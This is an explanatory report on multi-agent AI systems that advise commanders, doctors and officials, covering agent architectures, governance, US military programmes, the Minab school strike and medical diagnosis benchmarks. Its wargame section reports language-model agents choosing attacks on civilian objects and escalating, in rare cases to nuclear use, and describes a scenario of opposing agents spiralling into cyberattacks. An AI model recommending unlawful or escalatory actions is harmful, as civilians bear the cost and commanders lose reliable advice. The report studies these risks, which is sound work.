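# Multi-agent AI systems in defence, healthcare and policy advice: risks and human oversight

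## What multi-agent systems are and what an advisory role is

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents that use each other's outputs as inputs during a task. Armed forces, hospitals and governments are testing these systems, and in some cases using them, to help analyse threats, diagnose patients and prepare policy advice. The agents' intended role is usually advisory, meaning that they supply information, options or recommendations, and a person with the authority to do so makes the decision.

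There is no consensus on what defines an AI agent, but most definitions include planning, deciding and acting over several steps, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

### From a language model to an agent

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. By itself it only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send an email. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools.

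What turns the model into an agent is ordinary software around it, and above all a control loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, break the loop into three steps: the model plans how to make progress, the software carries out the chosen action, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next plan. The loop lets the system try something else when its first attempt fails. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without it as an agent at all. A program that pushes a document through three model calls in a fixed order is, on their terms, a workflow, whatever the vendor calls it. ("Plans" is shorthand. The model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.)

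Tools are the functions that the model can call through this software, such as searching a database, running a calculation, sending a message or changing an entry in a patient's record. They determine what the agent can do to the world outside it. IMDA calls this range of possible actions the action-space and distinguishes it from autonomy, the degree to which an agent can decide for itself how to reach its goal. The two can vary independently. A hospital agent that can only read records but plans its own search has a small action-space and a fair amount of autonomy, while an agent that can change prescriptions but follows a written procedure line by line has a larger action-space and little autonomy.

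Memory is the information that the system stores and can bring back to the model. Some of it lasts only for the session, and some persists for weeks and passes from one user to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that keeps the picture of the surrounding sea when one naval watch hands over to the next. This is convenient, but an agent that accumulates memory is no longer quite the same system that testers examined a month ago, even if nobody has changed the software.

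The same paper treats the trajectory, rather than the single answer, as the unit of an agent's behaviour. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, tool uses and messages by which a system reaches its output. Because each step feeds the next, small variations accumulate, and the same question asked twice can lead to different sources and a different recommendation. It can also lead to the same recommendation, once by sound reasoning and once by luck. A reader can tell these two cases apart only if someone has kept a record of the trajectory, which Reid and colleagues call a trace.

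### One question through three arrangements

Agents form a group once they are linked. Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. Several copies of the same agent can run at once. Each copy has its own working text and counts as a separate agent, so a group of ten agents may use only one model.

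Designers usually arrange these groups in one of three ways. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. A doctor wants to add an antibiotic for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect and raise the risk of bleeding. The doctor asks the system whether the combination is safe and expects a short note in reply.

In a **fixed sequence**, agents work in an order that never changes. One agent reads the patient's record and lists the current medicines, the kidney function and any allergies. A second looks up interactions between those medicines and the antibiotic, and a third turns the findings into a note. Each agent still runs its own loop within its stage, which separates a sequence of agents from a mere workflow. For example, the record agent may search again if it finds no recent kidney test. IMDA recommends this arrangement for well-defined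 tasks with clear steps. Its weakness is that later agents rely on what earlier ones pass on. If another clinic prescribed the warfarin and the record agent misses it, the interaction agent receives a list without warfarin and has no reason to look for it.

**An orchestrator with subagents.** An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task, assigns the parts to subagents and combines their results. Here the orchestrator sends three subagents at the same time to check the patient's record, the interaction database and the hospital's prescribing guideline. The record subagent reports poor kidney function, which the original plan did not cover, so the orchestrator starts another subagent to check the dose, then merges everything into the note. Some systems create new subagents mid-task without a person's involvement, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of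 agentic AI services* (2026) calls "spawning". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a lead agent to coordinate parallel subagents in its Research product. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that subagents generally do not see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all the work that follows suffers.

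**A debate among peers.** In a debate, no agent is in charge. Three agents receive the same file, perhaps with instructions to approach it as a pharmacist, a kidney specialist and a general physician. Each writes an answer, reads the other two and revises its own. After a set number of rounds, the software takes a vote or one agent writes up the common position. If two agents approve the drug combination and the pharmacist agent objects, the other two see the objection before any note reaches the doctor. Debate is a more structured version of what Reid and colleagues, in their 2025 report, call a collaborative swarm, in which agents with different specialisms exchange messages freely and decide among themselves how to divide the work. They suggest using a swarm for exploratory problems, such as forecasting a threat from geopolitical, technical and legal angles at once. A swarm is probably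 more complex than a question about warfarin requires.

Real systems mix these designs. An orchestrator may send one contested point to a small debate, or run a fixed sequence as one of its subagents.

### Why anyone uses several agents

One reason to use several agents is specialisation. An agent with a narrow job needs fewer instructions and tools. IMDA also notes a security benefit, which is that an organisation can set each agent's permissions separately and so, for instance, keep the agent that searches the web from accessing patient records. Another reason is that agents can work in parallel, which saves time and gets round the limit on how much text a single model can take in at once.

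Mutual checking is the reason with the most obvious appeal in medicine and defence. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues compare it with ensemble methods in machine learning, in which several predictors vote and their individual errors partly cancel out. If three agents each answer 80 per cent of cases correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right in about 90 per cent of cases. If all three go wrong on the same cases, the majority is right in only 80 per cent, the same as a single agent, but the doctor sees a unanimous panel even when the answer is wrong. Agents that share a model are often closer to this second case than their designers hope.

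Most tasks may not need a group of agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months building elaborate groups of agents, then found that better instructions to a single agent gave equivalent results. The company names three situations in which several agents consistently do better: when irrelevant material crowds a single agent's working text, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when specialisation improves the choice of tools or the focus on the task. It does not list having agents check each other's work. This evidence comes from a vendor's experience with its customers, not a controlled comparison, but Anthropic earns money from model use and has little commercial reason to discourage customers from running more agents. Its later *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises starting with the simplest pattern that could work.

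Industry practice seems to fit this caution. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Coding tools were the main exception. Elsewhere, the usual design was a router that passes a customer's query to one specialist agent, often with only one agent active at a time. The companies were online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, so the finding may not apply to hospitals or armed forces.

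In medical research, by contrast, Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) judged that about 82 per cent of the 49 studies they reviewed in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* had a fully implemented multi-agent design. The studies were published between October 2023 and June 2025 and mostly covered early-stage systems, so the figure does not show how many such systems are in use on hospital wards.

### Three things that look similar

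A developer can put the same question to one model twenty times and keep the most common answer, or treat wide disagreement as a sign that the answers are made up. Vatsal and colleagues mention both techniques. Neither technique creates a multi-agent system, because no run uses another run's answer as input. However many models or runs are involved, they form a multi-agent system only if cutting the communication between them would make a difference.

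A drone swarm is a set of vehicles that coordinate their movements. Many swarms do so by fixed control rules about distance and heading, with no language model anywhere. Roboticists have long called these multi-agent systems as well, and on the older, broader usage they are right. The agents that advise commanders, doctors and officials are software, and what they exchange is mostly text. (It does not help that both IMDA and the 2025 Australian report use "swarm" for groups of software agents.)

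A simulated population is a set of AI agents used to predict how the citizens, officials or organisations they represent would react. Its user wants to see how the agents behave, whereas the user of an advisory group wants the analysis that the agents produce together. A thousand simulated voters who each fill in a questionnaire alone are not a multi-agent system, because they are not linked. If they first argue with one another about a new tax, they are a multi-agent system whose purpose is prediction. A group of agents that prepares policy advice might use such a population as one of its tools.

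### Who controls the agents

The same arrangement of agents can be easy or nearly impossible to govern, depending on who owns its parts. The two Australian reports sort systems by this ownership. The Gradient Institute wrote them with funding from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which has not adopted them as policy. The 2025 report covers only the simplest setting, in which one organisation controls everything. The 2026 report adds two more settings and distinguishes all three by the minimum set of rules that apply to both agents in any interaction.

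Under singular governance, one organisation deploys all the agents, sets their goals and permissions, and can inspect or stop any of them. A hospital that runs the warfarin system for its own doctors is an example. Governance is still singular if the hospital uses an outside company's model, because Reid and colleagues regard an organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring their own agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none of them controls the whole. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a plain-language summary of the longer study, compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because a shared framework covers both. Richard and colleagues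 include a military version among their scenarios: each member of a coalition runs its own system, with its own rules of engagement and secrecy classifications, and all of these systems serve as subagents to a coalition orchestrator. Two divisions of one ministry would also qualify as separate organisations if each had its own authority over its agents.

An open environment has no central authority, and an agent meets other agents that its owner knows little or nothing about, so distrust is the sensible default. A ministry's agent works under these conditions when it exchanges messages with unknown agents on the public internet.

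An organisation can misjudge which setting it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a service designed for human customers becomes a different kind of system once a customer sends an agent instead, because the group then includes an agent that the organisation does not govern. A benefits office that built its enquiry system for human claimants could end up in this position without changing its code.

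### The advisory role

Systems in an advisory role are usually called decision support systems. They supply information, options or recommendations to a person who has the authority to decide. Because the definition concerns authority, a system can meet it however independently it works before it reports.

That independence varies. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the most restrictive, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the person approves significant steps and can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures. At the loosest, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. An advisory system could do its own research at any of these levels, since a doctor would not want to approve two hundred database searches one by one. It is advisory because its output goes to a person,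 and nothing happens to the patient until that person acts. The warfarin system is advisory while it writes notes, but not if it cancels the antibiotic order itself. The distinction is not always clear, because a system that chooses which sources to consult also shapes the information the decision-maker relies on, as Richard and colleagues observe of commanders.

In defence, agents work mostly within command and control, which is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. The United States Department of War announced in June 2026 that its Agent Network would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An error in this work can lead to an attack on the wrong people. In healthcare, researchers ask agents to analyse records, propose a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's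 findings) and plan treatment. A missed condition or a wrong dose can do permanent harm before anyone notices. In government, agents gather evidence, draft options and estimate how people will respond. A mistake that passes into law or a budget affects a whole population and may take years to undo.

In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies, including the American National Security Agency and the British National Cyber Security Centre, advise organisations to use agentic AI only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They note at the start that such systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

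## Military threat analysis and planning

On 25 June 2026 the United States Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, a programme to connect AI agents that analyse operational data and recommend courses of action to commanders. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents turn what they find into options "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the programme with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The programme builds on Palantir's command-and-control software, and Lumbra supplies technology for coordinating the agents.

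The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This rules out a system that picks and attacks a target on its own, but it still allows agents to find, rank and recommend targets. Other official descriptions suggest that they will. Officials named predictive targeting among the first uses, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gives the programme's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result.

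"Launched" may also overstate the project's progress, since the office describes the work as agent development and experimentation. The department promises testing throughout development and fielding, but it published no test results with the announcement. "Within seconds" is therefore an official claim about speed without published results to support it, and the department gave no figure for how often the options are good.

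Individual commands have been building agents too. Mitchell (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported in October that an Army cyber task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team composed of agents, which seems to describe a plan rather than a working team. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, described how technologists worked beside operators at Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies, and prototyped dozens of apps during the war with Iran.

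### Maven and the case for speed

Agent Network builds on the Maven Smart System, which US forces already use in combat. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* traces Maven to 2017, when the Pentagon began applying machine learning to drone footage. Google, the first partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over and built a command-and-control platform that draws on more than 150 sources, including satellites, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue. Another component proposes which weapons to assign to each target. ABC 17 News reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how targets then move into a workflow for military leaders to consider.

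Most of Maven is not a multi-agent system. An image classifier that draws a yellow box around an object does not pursue a goal over several steps. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, surveyed American defence contracts and could only infer that Maven uses language models. NBC News later reported that Palantir's software relies partly on Anthropic's Claude models. Maven's record is therefore evidence about fast decision support in general and about the system to which the Pentagon is now adding agents, but it provides little evidence about how well agents cooperate.

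Maven is in wide use, though. It had more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, when the Pentagon was preparing to give it permanent funding. By September a Pentagon official put the figure at more than 100,000 personnel, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. (The two counts may not measure the same thing.)

The first argument for such systems is that militaries collect more data than their analysts can process. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that drone footage suited machine learning because there was a great deal of it and watching it was repetitive and very tiring. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts, and he favours AI in target selection for that reason. Missile defence may be the most persuasive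 example. The analyst Aaron McLean argued in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept and with what.

Stanley also conceded that good image recognition was not enough. Analysts were still moving between eight disconnected screens, and the larger gain came from software built around how people make decisions. This is probably the best argument for adding agents, since an agent with tools can fetch information from one system and transfer it to another.

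Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that then oversaw Maven, said Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people. Neither figure shows how many of the targets were correct. The figures come from different settings, but if 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

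### Prototypes, office tools and a proposal

Thunderforge is a prototype that applies AI agents to military planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US forces, awarded the project in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) lists its tasks as developing campaigns, generating courses of action, wargaming them and allocating resources. The unit also wants it to draft operations plans and orders. The Indo-Pacific and European Commands are the first partners, with the other combatant commands to follow. These aims do not show that any command has planned an operation better or faster with Thunderforge.

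Agent Designer is already available, and its uses are much more modest. It runs on GenAI.mil, the Department of War's portal to commercial AI models, and lets any of the department's 3 million personnel build a custom assistant without writing code. The examples in the department's *Launch of Agent Designer* are mostly office work, such as writing after-action reports and memos or analysing financial data. Each assistant is at most a single agent. But users can share their assistants with their teams, and if one assistant uses another's memo as a source, the two form a multi-agent system without anyone having designed it.

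*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) outlines a design for Brazil's navy, army and air force. An orchestrator splits an officer's request among specialised agents, each with access to a restricted set of tools and data. Every recommendation must include its chain of evidence, and a human must approve anything that could affect operational or weapon systems. In administrative work, the agents can query and consolidate non-sensitive data fairly freely, but at the tactical level they can only issue alerts and suggestions.

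Braga and colleagues have not built the system. They propose testing a prototype in a simulated joint exercise and measuring, among other things, how long it takes to produce an option, how its recommendations compare with courses of action that experts define, and how often and how quickly people approve or override it. These measurements would be more informative than the American announcements. They also point to research in which agents that performed well on short tasks did worse on long ones, which is a concern for campaign planning.

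Drinkall concentrated on the United States because it offers the most extensive public evidence, but also noted British trials of training platforms and intelligence tools that use language models, and China's decision to make AI in military planning a national priority. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. Kekatos and colleagues note that NATO's revised AI strategy addresses generative AI and calls for a testing capability that the whole alliance can use. None of this shows that Britain, NATO or China has a group of planning agents in service, but armed forces keep such systems secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that none exists.

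### One planning cycle, step by step

A hypothetical case shows how the parts would work together. It follows the general pattern of the Brazilian design, with three invented subagents. An island garrison has fuel for five days. A supply ship can reach it in three days through a strait, but the enemy may have moved a missile launcher to the shore. The commander asks for options.

1. The orchestrator divides the request into tasks and attaches the commander's limits to each: the rules of engagement, the list of protected sites and the deadline.

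2. The collection subagent, which deals with the gathering of intelligence, searches recent reports. The last sighting of the launcher is nine hours old, and one drone could look again tonight. Meanwhile the sustainment subagent, which covers fuel, ammunition and transport, calculates that the ship can wait up to two days or take a longer route that adds one. The strike subagent matches available weapons to the launcher and estimates the danger to civilians nearby.

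3. The orchestrator compares the results and finds a conflict. The strike plan uses the drone to guide a missile at the very time when the collection plan has it searching the coast. The strike also depends on a fresh location. The orchestrator puts the search first and sends the strike subagent back to revise its timing.

4. The system plays each option against a simulated opponent, which is the kind of automated wargaming that Thunderforge's sponsors have in mind.

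5. The commander receives three options with the evidence for each. The force can search tonight and strike if the drone finds the launcher. It can send the ship the long way, which leaves one day's fuel in reserve, or hold the ship for up to two days, which leaves none.

6. The commander chooses, perhaps after asking for an option that is not on the list. The system drafts the orders, a person approves them, and the agents watch for changes that would start the cycle again.

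Military writers often describe such a cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model that the American strategist John Boyd developed from air combat in the Korean War. Drinkall uses it to separate systems that help people observe and orient themselves from systems such as Thunderforge, which influence the decision by proposing courses of action. The island case combines both kinds. The collection subagent describes the situation, the strike subagent proposes an attack, and the commander reads a single summary of their work. The commander will learn that the sighting is nine hours old only if that detail remains after two rounds of summarising.

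### How models behave in simulated crises

A planning system could carry out all six steps smoothly and still recommend an unlawful attack. Drinkall tested for this tendency in 90 simulated crises across three regions. AI agents played the nations involved and chose actions from a fixed list over a series of turns. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, in their ordinary commercial or public versions.

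Two of the measures cover the agents' attacks on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid as targets, and on dual-use objects, which serve both civilian and military purposes. The other two record the average and maximum simulated non-combatant casualty value, a score for the civilian harm attached to an action.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. Their average harm scores were 28.4 and 17.6 respectively. Across the simulations, the average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns.

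The difference between models seems the most useful result. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model to deploy also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. This matters in practice because armed forces change models for reasons unrelated to targeting behaviour. In March 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon called for the company's technology to be removed from military operations within six months. After such a change, a planning system can recommend different actions even if its name, screens and approval procedure stay the same.

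The absolute rates deserve less weight. Newer models have replaced all three, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The agents also acted as whole governments, with no officer reviewing their proposals first. The benchmark compares models only with one another, so it cannot show whether human planners would have chosen fewer civilian strikes in the same crises. It does show that a commercial model's ordinary safety training does not guarantee lawful targeting advice.

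Earlier wargame studies had similar results. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let eight AI-run nations interact. All five models they tested escalated in some form, and in rare cases agents used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the study matters mainly as the start of this line of research.

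### Could opposing agents drive each other to escalate?

Both experiments put AI agents on every side of a crisis. In a 2025 essay, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) considered what might happen if real adversaries did the same. Suppose two states use agents for cyber attack and defence. One state's attacking agent may learn that more aggressive intrusions get it further into the other's network, while the other state's defending agent may learn that active defence works better than passive defence. Each change gives the other side's agent a reason to go further, and the two states could end up exchanging cyberattacks with real-world consequences. This could happen without either agent malfunctioning, since each would be doing well at the goal its owner set.

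SIPRI cites the flash crash of 2010 as a precedent. Trading algorithms reacted to one another and contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The comparison works best for cyber defence, where defenders may have to respond within seconds and are strongly tempted to let software act alone.

The comparison with trading algorithms works less well for planning tools. Trading algorithms could buy and sell without human approval, whereas an advisory agent's plan takes effect only if a commander decides to act on it. That puts a person, and usually some hours, between one side's move and the other's reply. SIPRI presents the spiral as a scenario that depends on the absence of proper human oversight and measures to manage escalation, and it gives no recorded case between states. The scenario also assumes that the agents learn from earlier clashes, which is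 doubtful. A language model does not normally change through use, so its agent would have to store lessons in memory, or its developers would have to retrain it on the results of those clashes. Either process would give people a chance to notice the agent's behaviour drifting.

One version of the worry still holds despite these objections, and it does not require the agents to become more aggressive. If both sides believe that the faster staff wins, each has a reason to shorten its own review, which reduces the human delay separating the two sets of agents.

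### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, though counts vary somewhat. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of an American missile that Iran does not possess. A UN-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the White House dismissed the mission's work.

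Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, relayed in the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, that drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed walls and entrances separating it from the compound by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures a year later. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

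AI played some part in the wider campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reported in March. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the target preparation that used to take hours. They also said that some Central Command personnel relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. The claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike is based on this account.

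Nobody has established publicly that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that a language model or a group of agents handled the school's file. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and whether a person had verified the target. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

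Some of the causes were human and would have mattered even without AI. The administration had ordered an overwhelming air assault, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut the teams that work to limit civilian harm, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site beforehand, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. These causes are hard to separate, so it is unclear how much difference the software made. Perhaps a slower process would have caught the error, but the site had passed through later reviews without anyone correcting the database.

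The account of AI's role also rests on a single Bloomberg investigation, which the other newspaper reports repeat without independently confirming it. Bloomberg's sources spoke anonymously about an inquiry that the Pentagon has not released. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Pentagon officials intended in October to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although sources said it had been all but complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Drafts of the annual defence bill in both chambers of Congress include provisions meant to force the report's release. On 2 November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

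The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about AI. If a database is out of date, processing it faster only produces outdated targets sooner. But the 2019 observations existed, and a collection agent might be good at finding forgotten notes in unconnected systems if it had access to them. Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. If they work, they provide the check that some staff wrongly assumed Maven was performing in February.

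At a hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, critics of military AI warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The list includes nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir to explain what human approval had involved on the first day of the war.

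## Diagnosis and treatment planning

There is better public evidence on AI agents in medicine than in defence, because medical researchers publish their tests and journals sometimes publish the reviewers' objections. Most of these tests use simulated patients or old records, and they measure how well a system solves cases, which is only part of what a patient needs.

### A panel of simulated doctors

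Many earlier tests of medical AI gave a model the whole case at once and asked for the answer. A real doctor starts with much less and has to decide what to find out next. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype built at Microsoft for this harder task, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It begins with two or three sentences about a patient. At each turn it can ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis.

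A single language model plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest conditions and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those conditions apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests where they would be just as informative, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
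- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees on one of the three actions, and gives a diagnosis only if its certainty passes a threshold. In a version with a budget, a separate model call estimates the price of each proposed test and keeps a running total, and the panel can cancel tests once it has the prices. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the case independently and another panel chooses among their diagnoses.

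The five roles may not count as five agents. They share one model, and in the published transcript their remarks appear as successive lines of a single message, which looks more like one agent writing all five parts. The version with several panels is a clearer case of a multi-agent system, because the last panel works from the others' answers.

The pressure to save money can also improve the diagnosis, because questions are cheaper than scans. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisoning inside the hospital in its first round and asked about hand sanitiser before it ordered anything. The patient admitted it, and a targeted test supported the diagnosis, for a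 total of $795. (Nori and colleagues picked this example, so it illustrates the mechanism and says little about how often it works.)

### One case from start to finish

The appendix to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* includes a complete transcript of a case that Microsoft ran on 26 June 2025. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the case that day, so the answer is very unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

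A 63-year-old woman was short of breath and swollen with fluid. She had thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels, in the middle of her chest and at the back of her abdomen. The panel spent three rounds on questions. The answers showed that her breathlessness had developed over two months and that she had also been very thirsty and passing a lot of urine. She had started taking desmopressin eight days earlier. The panel asked why, and the reply was that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone deficiency that makes the kidneys lose too much water. The panel also asked about earlier scans, which showed thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

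At this point the panel's leading candidate was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can cause masses and scarring in many organs. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues, was second, and lymphoma was third. The panel chose a blood test for IgG4 as the most useful next step. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement could change the ranking in favour of Erdheim-Chester disease, but accepted that the blood test was quicker and cheaper.

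The IgG4 level was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease became the leading diagnosis. The panel then ordered a biopsy of the tissue near the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. All three results were consistent with the disease. The panel correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease and repeated the diagnosis when the software prompted it to confirm.

The replies in this exchange came from a second language model, the Gatekeeper, which had the full case file, including the diagnosis. When the panel ordered a test that the published case did not report, the Gatekeeper made up a result consistent with the rest of the file. Here it made up the normal IgG4 level, the microscopic appearance of the biopsy, the X-ray findings and the confirmation of diabetes insipidus, but the BRAF result came from the published case.

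The reason for this design was that in early trials the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", which hinted to the solver that it was no longer following the original doctors' approach. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis. But a result that a model writes to fit a known diagnosis is likely to be cleaner than a real one. A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or come back ambiguous, and the panel never had to deal with either problem here.

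### The comparison with physicians

Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, into exercises of this kind. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was close enough to the published one that treatment would stay largely the same. They estimated costs from one American health system's price list, plus $300 for each visit.

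| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

All three versions of the panel in the table used o3. Microsoft AI's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, presented the 85.5 per cent figure alongside the physicians' results.

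The physicians were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked under conditions that would be strange in a clinic. They typed questions to the Gatekeeper and could not consult colleagues or use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. Online sources were banned because the cases are published online and a search might have turned up the answers, but the ban also removed the guidelines and reference works that doctors rely on most when a case is unusual. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

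A primary care doctor who suspected Erdheim-Chester disease, or had no idea what was wrong, would refer the patient to a specialist, but the test scored doctors on finishing the diagnosis alone. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask whether such a system should compete with one physician or with a whole hospital team. They did not test it against a team, so the fourfold gap is between the panel and a generalist working alone.

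Other possible flaws in the comparison matter less. The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases while the AI systems attempted all 304, but the panel without a budget solved 83.9 per cent of those 56, slightly more than its overall rate. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training ended, so memorised answers probably don't explain the result. An AI judge, again based on o3, marked the answers, and in-house physicians who checked 112 of its verdicts disagreed with five, mostly because they thought the marking was too strict.

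The choice of cases is a bigger limitation. The journal selects them because they are difficult and instructive, and none of the patients turned out to be healthy or to have a harmless complaint. The benchmark's 304 cases therefore cannot measure false positives, where a system diagnoses a disease the patient does not have. Suppose that 1,000 people see their doctor about tiredness and five of them have a rare disease. A system that finds all five but wrongly suspects the disease in 5 per cent of the others would send about 50 people without the disease for scans and biopsies.

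### MIRA: one agent in a simulated health record

Two studies published in *Nature* on 17 June 2026 covered treatment as well as diagnosis. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated electronic health record. MIRA can take a history, order tests, prescribe medicines, schedule operations and arrange admission, using 11 tools that offer more than 85,000 options in total.

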